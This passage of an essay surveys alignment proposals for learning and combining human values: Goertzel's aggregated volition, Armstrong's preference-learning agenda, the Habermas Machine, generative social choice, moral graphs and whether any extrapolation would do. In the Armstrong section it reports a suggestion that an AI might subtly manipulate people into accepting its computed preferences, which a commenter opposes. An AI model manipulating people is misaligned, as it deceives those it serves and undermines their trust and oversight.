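*Arbital* suggests that programmers might have to build a system that learns goals, teach it to do what they know they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. The critic replies that the programmers had nothing definite in mind about these four questions for a machine to find. That is probably true of the exact level of detail a model needs. But people can mean something without being able to spell it out. Someone who has never thought about astrology in simulated worlds would still say, if asked, that they didn't want it there.

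One commenter accepted the description and defended the practice. To them, writing down directly what is good seemed hopeless, and success would amount to taking over the world on behalf of one's own values. Having a machine learn people's values seemed somewhat less hopeless, and giving it feedback on how well it was learning seemed better still. They described their own research as adding infinitely many layers, but conceded that the whole structure fails unless people put enough good information into each layer.

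Another commenter would look for ways to change people's values, choosing ways that people already consider good in the ordinary sense of the word. The critic asked where such a process should start, how it should proceed, and on what basis anyone should decide.

Whether more layers help depends on how much of the question each one settles. If every layer settled half of what the one before had left open, ten layers would leave less than a thousandth of the original question, but they would leave all of it if they merely restated it. Layers can also fail, and a plan that needs five layers to work, each with a 90 per cent chance, has only a 59 per cent chance of success.

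The odds improve if later layers can repair earlier mistakes, as Yudkowsky intended when he let the initial dynamic rewrite itself. But the dynamic can change only what its own rules allow, so a requirement of 90 per cent agreement could stay in place however many times the procedure runs.

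## Procedures that return an answer

An indirect definition specifies the right answer and leaves a future machine to find it. Other researchers instead start from wishes that people already have and choose a method that is sure to finish, accepting that the result will fall short of CEV. Language models have made this much easier, and researchers have now run such methods on hundreds or thousands of people.

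### Combining everyone's present goals

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, keeps the coherence and drops most of the extrapolation. Goertzel uses "volition" in its ordinary sense, for what a person chooses, so Fred's volition is to kill Steve. He distrusts Yudkowsky's sense of the word and explains why with a different example. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is clever and attractive. A machine examines his mind and finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that without this attraction the idea of marrying her would disgust him. It concludes that marrying Susie isn't part of his volition. Most people would resent this reasoning, although it is the same as in the murder case.

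The input to Goertzel's method is the goals and beliefs of everyone in a population. It needs both because many goals make sense only alongside certain beliefs. The method then searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- The set is logically consistent.
- It has a short description.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people hold.
- Evidence supports the beliefs in it.

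Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara answer three questions about farmland.

| Person | Would more forest prevent floods? | Is preventing floods worth losing farmland? | Should farmland return to forest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |

A set of answers is consistent if the third answer is yes exactly when the first two are both yes. Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers (yes, yes, no) are not. Of the four consistent sets, Ana's, Ben's and Cara's each match five of the nine answers in the table, and answering no to everything matches four, so similarity alone leaves a three-way tie. Strong evidence that forests prevent floods would count against Cara's set, but Ana's and Ben's would still be tied, and Ana and Ben disagree about what to do with the land.

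The result also depends on what "on average" means. Suppose two people want no farmland returned to forest and a third wants 90 per cent returned. Minimising the average distance from their answers gives 0, minimising the average squared distance gives 30 per cent, and minimising the maximum distance gives 45 per cent. Goertzel lists several more such choices, including how to measure evidence and how to weigh the four criteria against one another. He regards this freedom as an advantage and suspects that CEV would allow as much of it if anyone described CEV as precisely. His method therefore produces a family of answers, and he expects people to argue about which settings to use.

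A best set exists whenever there are finitely many candidates and someone has fixed the settings, but it can still be difficult to find. In experiments with a program for reasoning about probabilities, Goertzel repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to it. He takes this as a reason to doubt that step-by-step extrapolation would stay near what anyone values, and to search over whole sets instead.

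The output need not be something people would endorse on reflection, and it may include a compromise that nobody wants. Goertzel suggests counting only the goals people show in a reflective frame of mind, which would leave out what they want in a rage, but he concedes that this falls far short of the reflection in CEV. He stops there because he thinks Fred's life includes finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way, and a machine that decided it for him would take that away. Goertzel also acknowledges that, as a result, his machine would probably inherit more of humanity's faults.

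One reader objected that the four criteria ignore how strongly people hold a goal, so a majority's mild wish could override a minority's strongest one. Yudkowsky's filter was designed to prevent that. In 2012 Goertzel restated his proposal because readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging. According to LessWrong's entry on *Coherent Blended Volition*, he wanted to combine different perspectives in a "conceptual blend", a term from research on creativity. A blend might avoid lifeless compromises, but it is harder to compute than an average because someone has to decide when different values have blended well.

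Goertzel thought people could immediately build a prototype using simple software agents whose goals and beliefs are logical formulas. He expected that applying the procedure to the whole human population would require brain scans. A commenter asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before such scans, which is roughly what has happened.

### One person's preferences as a single scale

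Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer what someone wants from her behaviour without assumptions about her mistakes. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong proposed a research agenda built on one such assumption, that a person's preferences are found in her mental models, where she compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and prefers one of them. He calls these judgements partial preferences. Each has a weight that reflects how much better she finds the preferred situation and how much she cares about the comparison.

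The procedure collects partial preferences by asking Ana short hypothetical questions, because a long description might create the preference it was meant to uncover. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she hasn't considered. Her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences, then raise or lower the weights of these preferences. For example, a wish to be more generous would add weight to her generous preferences. The output is a utility function *U*, which gives every possible world a score.

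Simply adding up the preferences goes wrong. Say Ana prefers the flat to the cottage and the cottage to the houseboat, each with weight 1. Her preference for the flat over the houseboat already follows from these two, but if she also mentions it, adding it in doubles the distance between them. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* proposes a different rule. A preference with weight *w* for one option over another asks for a gap of *w* between their scores, and the procedure picks the scores that come closest to satisfying all the requests. For preferences between two options, it minimises

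*E* = ∑ *w*(*w* − gap)²

where the sum runs over all her preferences. Let *x* be the gap between flat and cottage and *y* the gap between cottage and houseboat. With all three weights equal to 1,

*E* = (1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² + (1 − *x* − *y*)²

which is smallest when *x* and *y* are both 2/3. The flat then scores 4/3 more than the houseboat. That lies between the 2 that her first two preferences imply together and the 1 that the third asks for.

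The rule also gives an answer when Ana's preferences are circular, a case that Szpilrajn's theorem excludes. If she prefers the flat to the cottage, the cottage to the houseboat and the houseboat to the flat, all with weight 1, the three options get equal scores. If the first preference has weight 3 instead, the flat scores about 2.29 more than the cottage, with the houseboat halfway between them. This ranking keeps her strong preference but reverses both of the weaker ones.

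If comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options, exactly one set of gaps minimizes *E*. The proof also gives a fast way to compute these gaps, by solving a system of linear equations. If no comparison connects two groups of options, the rule gives both groups the same average score. This is a convention and doesn't reflect Ana's opinion.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the rule to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preference for a cube being in the cube bin rather than the egg bin has weight 20. Its preferences for the cube bin over the floor, and for the floor over the egg bin, have weight 12 each. The corresponding weights for eggs are each 3 lower. The procedure gives 10.46 points for a correctly sorted cube and 8.60 for a correctly sorted egg. One of the robot's meta-preferences, that cubes and eggs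 should matter equally, is strong enough to move every weight by 1, which changes the two scores to about 9.84 and 9.22.

The method works less well for the conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move to the right along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. Since nothing connects the two groups, the convention about averages applies, and an egg at the left end of the belt scores 2 while an egg on the floor scores 0. The robot would then gain from leaving eggs on the belt, although none of its preferences favours that. A second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, removes the problem. But the robot has this meta-preference only because its designer gave it one, and a real person might have none that cancels an artefact of the method.

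The toy model also includes a little extrapolation. When asked in advance, the robot values a second robot's sorting as much as its own. When asked halfway through the work, it cares more about its own sorting until it has caught up with the other robot. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for following its expected later views, the procedure uses the halfway answer, even if the robot now wrongly predicts those views.

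Apart from such cases, Armstrong doesn't try to find what a person would want after ideal reflection. His procedure removes preferences that rest on factual errors, so it would choose box B for Fred. But if someone is selfish or bigoted, her scores will reflect that unless her own meta-preferences oppose it. The result may also fail the test of approval afterwards, since Armstrong expects almost everyone to resist a machine telling them what they really want. He suggests letting people take part in building the scores and even considers having the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting the result. A commenter thought it better to let people change the scores and learn from the consequences, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less.

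Nobody can yet run the procedure on a person, because it needs to identify what the parts of her mental models refer to. One critic gave the example of valuing happy minds. To extend that preference to every possible world, the procedure would have to identify which physical systems have minds. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this, but he argued that even a rough version of the result would avoid many disasters. A rough version would include, for example, people's preference that an AI not abolish human company just because it is sometimes painful. His argument seems right for outcomes that nearly everyone already condemns, but a rough version gives little guidance on farmland.

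For a whole population, one could weight each person's scores and add them. *Combining individual preference utility functions* points out the difficulty that many preferences are about other people's lives, including wishes to spread a religion or a culture. Armstrong suggests removing wishes for others to be worse off before adding the scores. Like Cederborg's proposal, this requires deciding which wishes to remove.

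### The Habermas Machine

Language models made it possible to ask people for their views in their own words and process the replies systematically. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that writes a statement for a small group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

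A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick out the best drafts.
3. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule selects a winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
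5. The machine uses the opinions and critiques to write revised statements, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, gives 32 as an example of how many statements the first model might draft. According to the essay, the simulated election contributed most to the high level of endorsement. The voting rule also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, and it avoids the problem that near-copies cause for the Borda count.

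To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither side could use critiques, so the test doesn't show that the machine would outdo a skilled mediator with time to listen.

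In three further sets of groups, members chose the statement revised after their critiques over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have done so only because they had put effort into the revision. To test this, another 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked later statements written with and without the critiques. They preferred the statements written with the critiques.

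The revised statements also reflected dissent more strongly. When a group was divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of its members on average. The researchers placed each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement and estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced the group statement. Those opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Of all the conditions for membership, the output comes closest to meeting approval afterwards, since real people read the statement and say whether they agree with it. But people can agree with a statement without wanting the same thing. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, someone may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. Five people divided over the voting age could all accept a paragraph that sets out both sides, but that paragraph would not help a machine decide what to do.

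The procedure also does little to idealise the participants. It doesn't check facts, so badly informed opinions can produce a badly informed statement. Participants deal with the machine privately and never talk to each other, which protects shy members but loses most of what people gain from thinking together. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics and argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Yudkowsky's phrase about having grown up further together suggests that this side matters for CEV too.

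Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence either, because the votes in the simulated election are predictions. The later essay warns that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Their predicted votes would count equally but might differ from the votes they would have cast. The real ranking in the third step corrects some of this, but only among the drafts selected using the predictions.

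### A representative list of statements

A group that disagrees may be better served by several statements than by one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out to produce a short list in which each statement speaks for an equal share of the people. Any possible statement is a candidate, including ones that nobody has written yet. The method can't test them all, so it relies on an imaginary helper that can answer two kinds of query:

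- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A generative query asks for the statement that a given number of people in a group would rate most highly. More exactly, for a number *r*, it asks for the statement whose *r*th-highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

For 100 people and a list of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method makes a generative query with *r* = 20, adds the resulting statement to the list, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on, until everyone has a statement.

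The list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If a group of at least 20 people would all rate the same statement 4 or more, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate 4 or more. When the method first set aside a member of such a group, the whole group was still present, so at least one possible statement had a 20th-highest rating of 4 or more. The query returned a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, and the method assigned it to the 20 people who rated it highest. All 20, including the member of the group, therefore rated it 4 or more.

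This proof is constructive, provided that something can answer the queries. The condition it proves is modest, however, because one satisfied member is enough and the other 19 may dislike the statements assigned to them. A slightly stronger condition would require that no such group has an alternative that all its members prefer to their own statements. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no list meets this condition. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in related elections, so a suitable list may not exist here, and may be hard to find if it does.

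Language models can answer both kinds of query, though imperfectly. In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 people in the United States and used their method to produce five statements. They then showed the statements to 100 new people and matched each statement to an equal share of them. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Since the new participants hadn't supplied the original opinions, this shows that the statements weren't merely fitted to the people who had.

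A generative query has to include the opinions of everyone in the group, so as the population grows, the query can become too long for a language model to read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees the condition with shorter queries must make exponentially many of them. If people's opinions follow sufficiently simple patterns, however, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

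The original guarantee assumes that the language model answers perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, allow for mistakes. A model may wrongly estimate how much someone likes a statement, miss the most popular one, or search only among texts shorter than the limit, as GPT-4o tended to do. The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If 100 people share a limit of 100 words, a statement of 20 words needs 20 supporters.

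Their method starts at the highest level of approval and looks for statements with enough supporters at that level, with longer statements needing more. It adds each statement it finds and sets that statement's supporters aside, then moves down a level when it can't find any more. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If the model's answers are perfect, a group of 20 that agrees on a 20-word statement is entitled to be represented. With worse answers, the group might have to contain 30 people, or its members might have to be two levels less satisfied than they could have been, before the result violated the guarantee. Running the method doesn't require knowing how large the errors are, but working out what it guarantees does.

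Measuring length also prevents misleading balance. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, a list with one short statement for each side gives both the same space. Under the condition Boehmer and colleagues use, statements for the nine must fill nine tenths of the available words.

Boehmer and colleagues built a version called PROSE that needs only ordinary text from each person. They tried it on four collections of text, drawn from drug reviews and from an online deliberation about improving a city. In every case, PROSE did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. But a language model also estimated how satisfied people would be, whereas participants in the abortion pilot reported their own satisfaction, so the comparison is weaker evidence about what people would think of the lists.

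A representative list can help someone understand a population, but its statements may contradict one another. It therefore isn't a candidate for what people want in common, and neither is a Condorcet winning set.

### Steps that people call wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, come closer to reflection. A chatbot asks participants how they think an AI should respond to someone, such as a person who wants advice about an abortion. It keeps asking until it can describe what the participant thinks one should pay attention to when making such a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues call the result a value, and the participant can correct the description.

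Participants then read short stories about someone who used to act on one value in that situation and now acts on another, and say whether the person has become wiser. If enough of them think so, the procedure draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The output is a network of values and arrows called a moral graph. An AI in that situation should follow the values that many arrows point to.

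Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though nothing in the procedure marked these people as experts.

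Each arrow resembles one application of the reflection map, and a value that no arrow leaves is a kind of fixed point for the group. But the participants judge a change in an imaginary person and needn't undergo it themselves. Different arrows can also come from different people. Ana may think that moving from the first value to the second makes someone wiser, and Ben may think the same about moving from the second to the third, without either of them accepting the move from the first to the third. A long chain could end at a value that means nothing to the people who hold the first one, which is what Yudkowsky meant by distance. And since different people judge different steps, the arrows might form a circle, in which case there is no wisest value.

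### Simulated opinions and changed minds

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice use language models to predict how people, as they are now, would react to statements they haven't seen. CEV requires extrapolating to what people would want if they themselves had changed, and success at predicting reactions to new statements doesn't establish that a model can do this.

Simulations of people as they are can be fairly accurate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. The model matched their answers to a long-running American social survey 85 per cent as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. But the people had done no special thinking in those two weeks, and a model that reproduces someone's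 present opinions perfectly might not predict how a good argument would affect her.

In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants said after a round of deliberation that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of cases and hadn't changed in 60 per cent. A simulation that assumed nobody ever changes their mind would therefore match most of these reports without modelling reflection.

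The same is true of whole populations. Tessler and colleagues held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions of an hour. These are some of the changes in opinion:

| Position | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
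| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |
| Oppose free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% |

Using the initial figures to predict the final ones would give an average error of about 10 points, and no error on Brexit, where opinion didn't move. A simulated assembly could therefore produce final figures fairly close to a real one's and still miss everything the deliberation contributed. The fair test is whether it predicts which opinions change and in which direction, and none of the experiments by Tessler, Fish or Boehmer and their colleagues tested a model this way.

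The assembly offers a little evidence that reflection moves different people's opinions in the same direction. Its members deliberated in separate small groups, yet on five of the nine questions opinion tended to move the same way across groups. The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum and weaker for pride, wages and emissions, and the shift on childcare could be chance. One machine wrote the statements for every group, so a slant in those statements might have pushed all the groups the same way. Tessler and colleagues looked for a link between the statements' slant and the way each group moved, and found none.

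Agreement within groups also increased. It was measured as the difference between the percentages on the two sides of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share entirely on one side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups came no closer together. Something about having a mediator seems to matter, whether it is a person or a machine, because opinions converged about as much when members preferred the human mediator's statement.

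This convergence may not be the kind CEV needs. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so on balance people moved towards the view most of their group already held. They may have heard better reasons from the larger side, or they may have wanted to agree. If they wanted to agree, a group that started with the opposite majority would have moved the other way. A simulation that predicted both results correctly would then show how people conform, but not what they would conclude if they knew more.

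## Whether any member will do

If reflection can end in many places, perhaps nobody needs to find a particular one. A commenter called orthonormal made this argument on LessWrong, and a participant in the 2024 exchange later quoted it in reply to Marcello's objection that moods and accidents could change the result of an extrapolation.

Orthonormal considers a class of procedures. In one, a computer emulates a thousand copies of Christiano, who live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what an AI should do with the physical universe. Once a large supermajority backs a plan that the AI can carry out, the AI carries it out. The plan may leave some decisions to another group of the same kind. Orthonormal concedes that the description omits a great deal and that slightly different versions could steer the AI towards very different futures, but would still consider a random draw from the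 class, honestly carried out, a pretty good outcome. CEV may have many right answers and still rule out a universe of paperclips.

Others reached a similar view by looking at how much CEV leaves open. In 2010 Nick Tarleton described it as a family of algorithms that correct people's factual beliefs, let them reflect, and combine their preferences. These three operations can be done in six orders, and the order can change the result. Take the answers that Ana, Ben and Cara gave about farmland, and suppose that forests do prevent floods. If the machine first corrects Cara, who thought they didn't, she switches to forest, and she and Ana outvote Ben. If the machine takes the vote first, Ben and Cara outvote Ana, and the farmland stays. Correcting the group's view afterwards changes nothing, because most of the group already believes that forests prevent floods.

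A commenter who discussed Tarleton's list wasn't troubled by this. They would accept any result that wasn't horrible, even if many others would have been better.

### Members and acceptable results

"Any member will do" means that people today would accept nearly every result that satisfies a given definition of CEV. No definition guarantees this, because the results that satisfy it depend on what people would want after long reflection, which may differ from what they want today.

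Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a result that may be in *M* but not in *A*. A version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy shows him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal, except that the patterns are "kind of like happiness", and it thinks they probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. The idealized version warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien that started out as him.

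A result can also be in *A* but not in *M*. One commenter imagined people designing a paradise for dogs by removing their urge to dominate one another. The dogs wouldn't complain afterwards, although many dogs today want to dominate others. The commenter suspected that there are endlessly many such paradises for people too, and that CEV need not be completely thorough. Another replied that not complaining about a change afterwards is different from willingly choosing it.

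If only *A* mattered, people could skip the extrapolation and pick whatever appeals to them today, as the ancient Greeks would have picked glorious death in battle. Any member would do by definition if only *M* mattered, even one that people today would hate. The commenter who wanted only to avoid horrible results has a more sensible position, in which the extrapolation sets the direction and present judgement only has to rule out disasters.

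Carlsmith gives a further reason not to let the definition settle the matter alone. Suppose what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. He would ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years. He can't answer by choosing a procedure that the copies would endorse after going through it, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing. He concludes that each procedure has only as much authority as people choose to give it. This makes a random draw easier to defend, since there may be no uniquely correct procedure for it to miss. It also means that choosing a class of procedures is a moral choice.

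### Drawing from the class

People who need a 300-digit prime test random numbers of that length. About one in 690 is prime, so two thousand tries are nearly always enough. If 99 in 100 were prime, they could skip the test and accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Similarly, if nearly all members of *M* were acceptable, designers could do without a reliable membership test. This would help greatly, because an imperfect test is of little use when good candidates are rare.

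But unlike a number, a procedure picked at random still has to be run to produce a result. A lottery can choose one name from a list of eight billion people. To get a member from that name, someone would have to emulate a thousand copies of the person and let them talk until they agreed. Nobody can emulate even one human brain today. Unless there is already a procedure that someone can run, a claim about how common good members are is a more encouraging existence claim, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one.

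The procedure must also finish. A thousand immortal copies might never reach a supermajority, and the designers would then need a fallback, which could matter more than the copies' discussions. Someone also has to specify how to make the draw. One designer might give every living person the same chance, while another might first choose a culture and then a person within it. The two designers could agree about which members are good and still disagree about how likely a draw is to produce one.

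The chance of a good result depends heavily on Orthonormal's condition that the draw be honestly carried out. Suppose 95 per cent of faithful runs end well, but only 10 per cent of faulty ones do. If the chance of a faithful run is 60 per cent, the chance of a good result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61 per cent. Even if every faithful run ended well, that would rise only to 64 per cent. Raising the chance of a faithful run to 90 per cent instead would bring it to 86.5 per cent. Drawing again doesn't help unless someone can tell which result is better.

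### Whose extrapolation would go badly

Nobody can make such a draw, so people have to guess how good members of the class would be. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) is optimistic even about someone he considers a bad man. He asks what Putin would want if he no longer had to hold on to power, could learn any fact, and could make himself wiser. His best guess is that the vast majority of people, including most of those we call evil, would create a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways.

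Habryka has several reasons for this:

- People exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Nearly every nation thinks its rivals' leaders are wicked, and those leaders rose mainly because they were competent.
- Much of what dictators do helps them stay in power. They buy off cronies and crush rivals because they would otherwise fall, and they may not enjoy it for its own sake.
- They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty, and would want some of this to last.
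- A ruler who hates Bob could torture Bob for ever, which would be terrible for Bob but small beside a whole civilisation. To outweigh the good, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims.
- A future that uses minds only as tools needn't contain much suffering. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing, and Habryka expects other highly specialised systems to be similar.

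In the discussion he was over 90 per cent confident about Putin. He doesn't claim that all people would converge, and he would prefer an extrapolation of his own values. He mainly compares Putin's extrapolation with an empty universe or one that a current language model would shape on its own. Being better than those is a much lower standard than being what people would want in common.

One critic replied that some people enjoy terrorising others, and that victims who felt nothing wouldn't satisfy them. A religious zealot might want sinners in hell as part of a just world, and still want this after he stopped believing in God. The critic also suggested that a selfish ruler might have no interest in a large civilisation, and could save nearly all the resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court that he terrorises. There would then be about as much terror as flourishing. Habryka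 answered that most people want children who have children of their own, and that their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. This answer works only if the ruler shares that wish and keeps it.

In a longer reply from May 2026, one writer argued that the order of events could decide the matter. If Hitler had gained perfect knowledge of economics and psychology first, he might have learned that Jews weren't responsible for what he blamed on them, and dropped his hatred. If he had first gained the power to modify himself, he might have foreseen this change and fixed the hatred in place. One reader objected that Hitler would have no reason to protect his hatred from the truth if he hated Jews only because he believed they did harm. The writer thought Hitler might also have enjoyed feeling superior, and that this motive could remain after his beliefs were corrected.

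The author guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would value suffering for its own sake even after extrapolation. Another reader thought that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the share is perhaps 10 per cent among those who would seize control of the future. (The second figure follows from the first if such people are eleven times as likely as others to seize control.) A third distinguished revenge on particular enemies from a wish for an amount of suffering that grows with the population, and thought that fewer than 5 per cent of people have the second. None of these figures comes from a study.

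The share of people who would produce a bad result matters a great deal if one person decides everything. Suppose a bad result is *k* times as bad as a good one is good. Picking that person at random is better on average than an empty universe if *k* is below 99 when 1 per cent of people would produce a bad result, below 19 when 5 per cent would, and below 1 when half would. Suffering on a cosmic scale might be far worse than ordinary happiness is good, so even the optimistic estimates are not entirely reassuring.

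The class of procedures matters at least as much as the share of bad people. A thousand copies of a sadist could easily form a supermajority for cruelty, whereas a thousand people drawn at random would include about fifty sadists if the share were 5 per cent, too few to pass a plan by themselves. According to the reply, a group is also safer because the kind members could choose something good for everyone, and the indifferent ones would go along if left alone. But sadists in a group could still bargain for some cruelty if the fallback for failed negotiations were bad enough, as the fanatics did in the example where the fallback was a random draw.

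### How narrow the target is

Kind people can also disagree about what to do with unlimited power. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that moral systems mostly agree in familiar cases, partly because people designed them to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But their principles, taken to an extreme, lead to very different worlds, perhaps a universe full of drugged rats or one full of people singing hymns forever.

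Suppose Ana thinks a life is worth *p* × *c*, where *p* is how pleasant it is and *c* is how much contact it has with reality, both between 0 and 1. Ben thinks it is worth *p*. As long as pleasant lives usually contain plenty of real friends and real work, Ana and Ben will recommend much the same policies. But if machines that simulate experiences are the best way to maximise pleasure, Ben's ideal future has *p* = 1 and *c* = 0, which Ana considers worthless.

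Some people expect reflection to bring Ana and Ben into agreement. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but he knows of no argument that this is enough to keep small differences from growing. He still thinks many people would do far better than a machine that makes paperclips, and would make the future a nice place to live.

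In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill set a higher standard. They divide the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability that this century doesn't end in a future of almost no value, and Flourishing is how good the future will be, on average, if we avoid such a future. If Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best future people could achieve, the expected value is 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would increase this only to 0.1, while raising Flourishing to 1 would increase it to 0.8. In these terms, someone who says that any member will do expects Flourishing to be high after a faithful extrapolation.

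In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The ship might arrive because the island is large or because the crew navigates well. They doubt that the island is large, partly because a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how many people live, how happy they are and how they treat other minds. If there are ten factors and each is at 80 per cent of its best level, the future has only about 11 per cent of the best possible value. If nine are perfect and one is at 1 per cent, it has only 1 per cent. A future that seems wonderful to nearly everyone in it could therefore lose most of its possible value because of one unnoticed moral mistake.

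How much value an imperfect future loses depends on the moral view. If the factors add up instead of multiplying, a future with nine perfect factors out of ten keeps at least 90 per cent of the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if it implies that small departures from the ideal lose most of the value. One such view is that value grows without limit in proportion to the resources people use well, so that a contented civilisation on a single planet has achieved almost nothing. People who find that absurd have a reason to think that a wider range of futures would keep most of the value.

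Even if the target is small, people might still aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, also doubt that they will. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may be too strange to motivate people. If there are none, people who start from different values probably won't all end up with the very specific ones required. Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. A few people who care about distant galaxies could take those and leave Earth to people who care mainly about Earth, and both groups would get most of what they want. But someone could also profit by threatening to create what others most dread, and such threats could destroy the gains from trade.

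Habryka could be right even if the target is as small as MacAskill and Moorhouse think. For example, 100 draws might include 4 that are worse than an empty universe, 90 that are better than that but have less than 1 per cent of the best possible value, and 6 that are close to the best. Then 96 draws would be better than an empty universe, but 94 would miss nearly all the value people could have achieved. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against imagining such futures as barren, since our own world without its pain might also have only a tiny fraction of the maximum value. Someone who compares the 90 draws with life today may be delighted with nearly all of them. So "any member will do" is plausible if people want a life much better than the present one, but much less plausible if they want the best that humanity could have had.

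### Stopping while the results agree

Designers could also stop the extrapolation early and settle for something less than a member. One defender of this idea compares extrapolation to walking down into a valley. From far away the valley seems to have one floor, but up close there are many hollows, and a small difference in the path decides which one the walker ends up in. The defender thinks of CEV as a guide to direction more than a destination, and would stop extrapolating while the direction is still clear.

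This suggests deciding when to stop by running several extrapolations side by side and watching how far apart they get. Suppose Ana now gives strangers a weight between 0.48 and 0.52, and nobody can measure it more exactly. The polarising map, which pushes middling values towards the extremes, widens the gap between the two ends from 0.04 to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.13 in the first three rounds, and to about 0.80 by the eighth. A machine that had to keep the gap below 0.1 would stop after two rounds.

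The machine would only need to simulate moderate changes in people, and people could check some of these against real changes. But this rule would give up the stability that made a fixed point attractive, and would miss any conclusion that takes longer to reach. A hundred copies of a Roman senator might agree, after some more reading and thought, that slavery was necessary. Under this rule, their agreement would be a reason to stop, even though stopping then would be too soon. A narrow gap shows that the extrapolations haven't diverged yet, but they may share a mistake.

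The same defender proposed settling the remaining conflicts by asking what would maximise evolutionary fitness. That would give a definite answer, but hardly anyone, on reflection, values only having as many descendants as possible.

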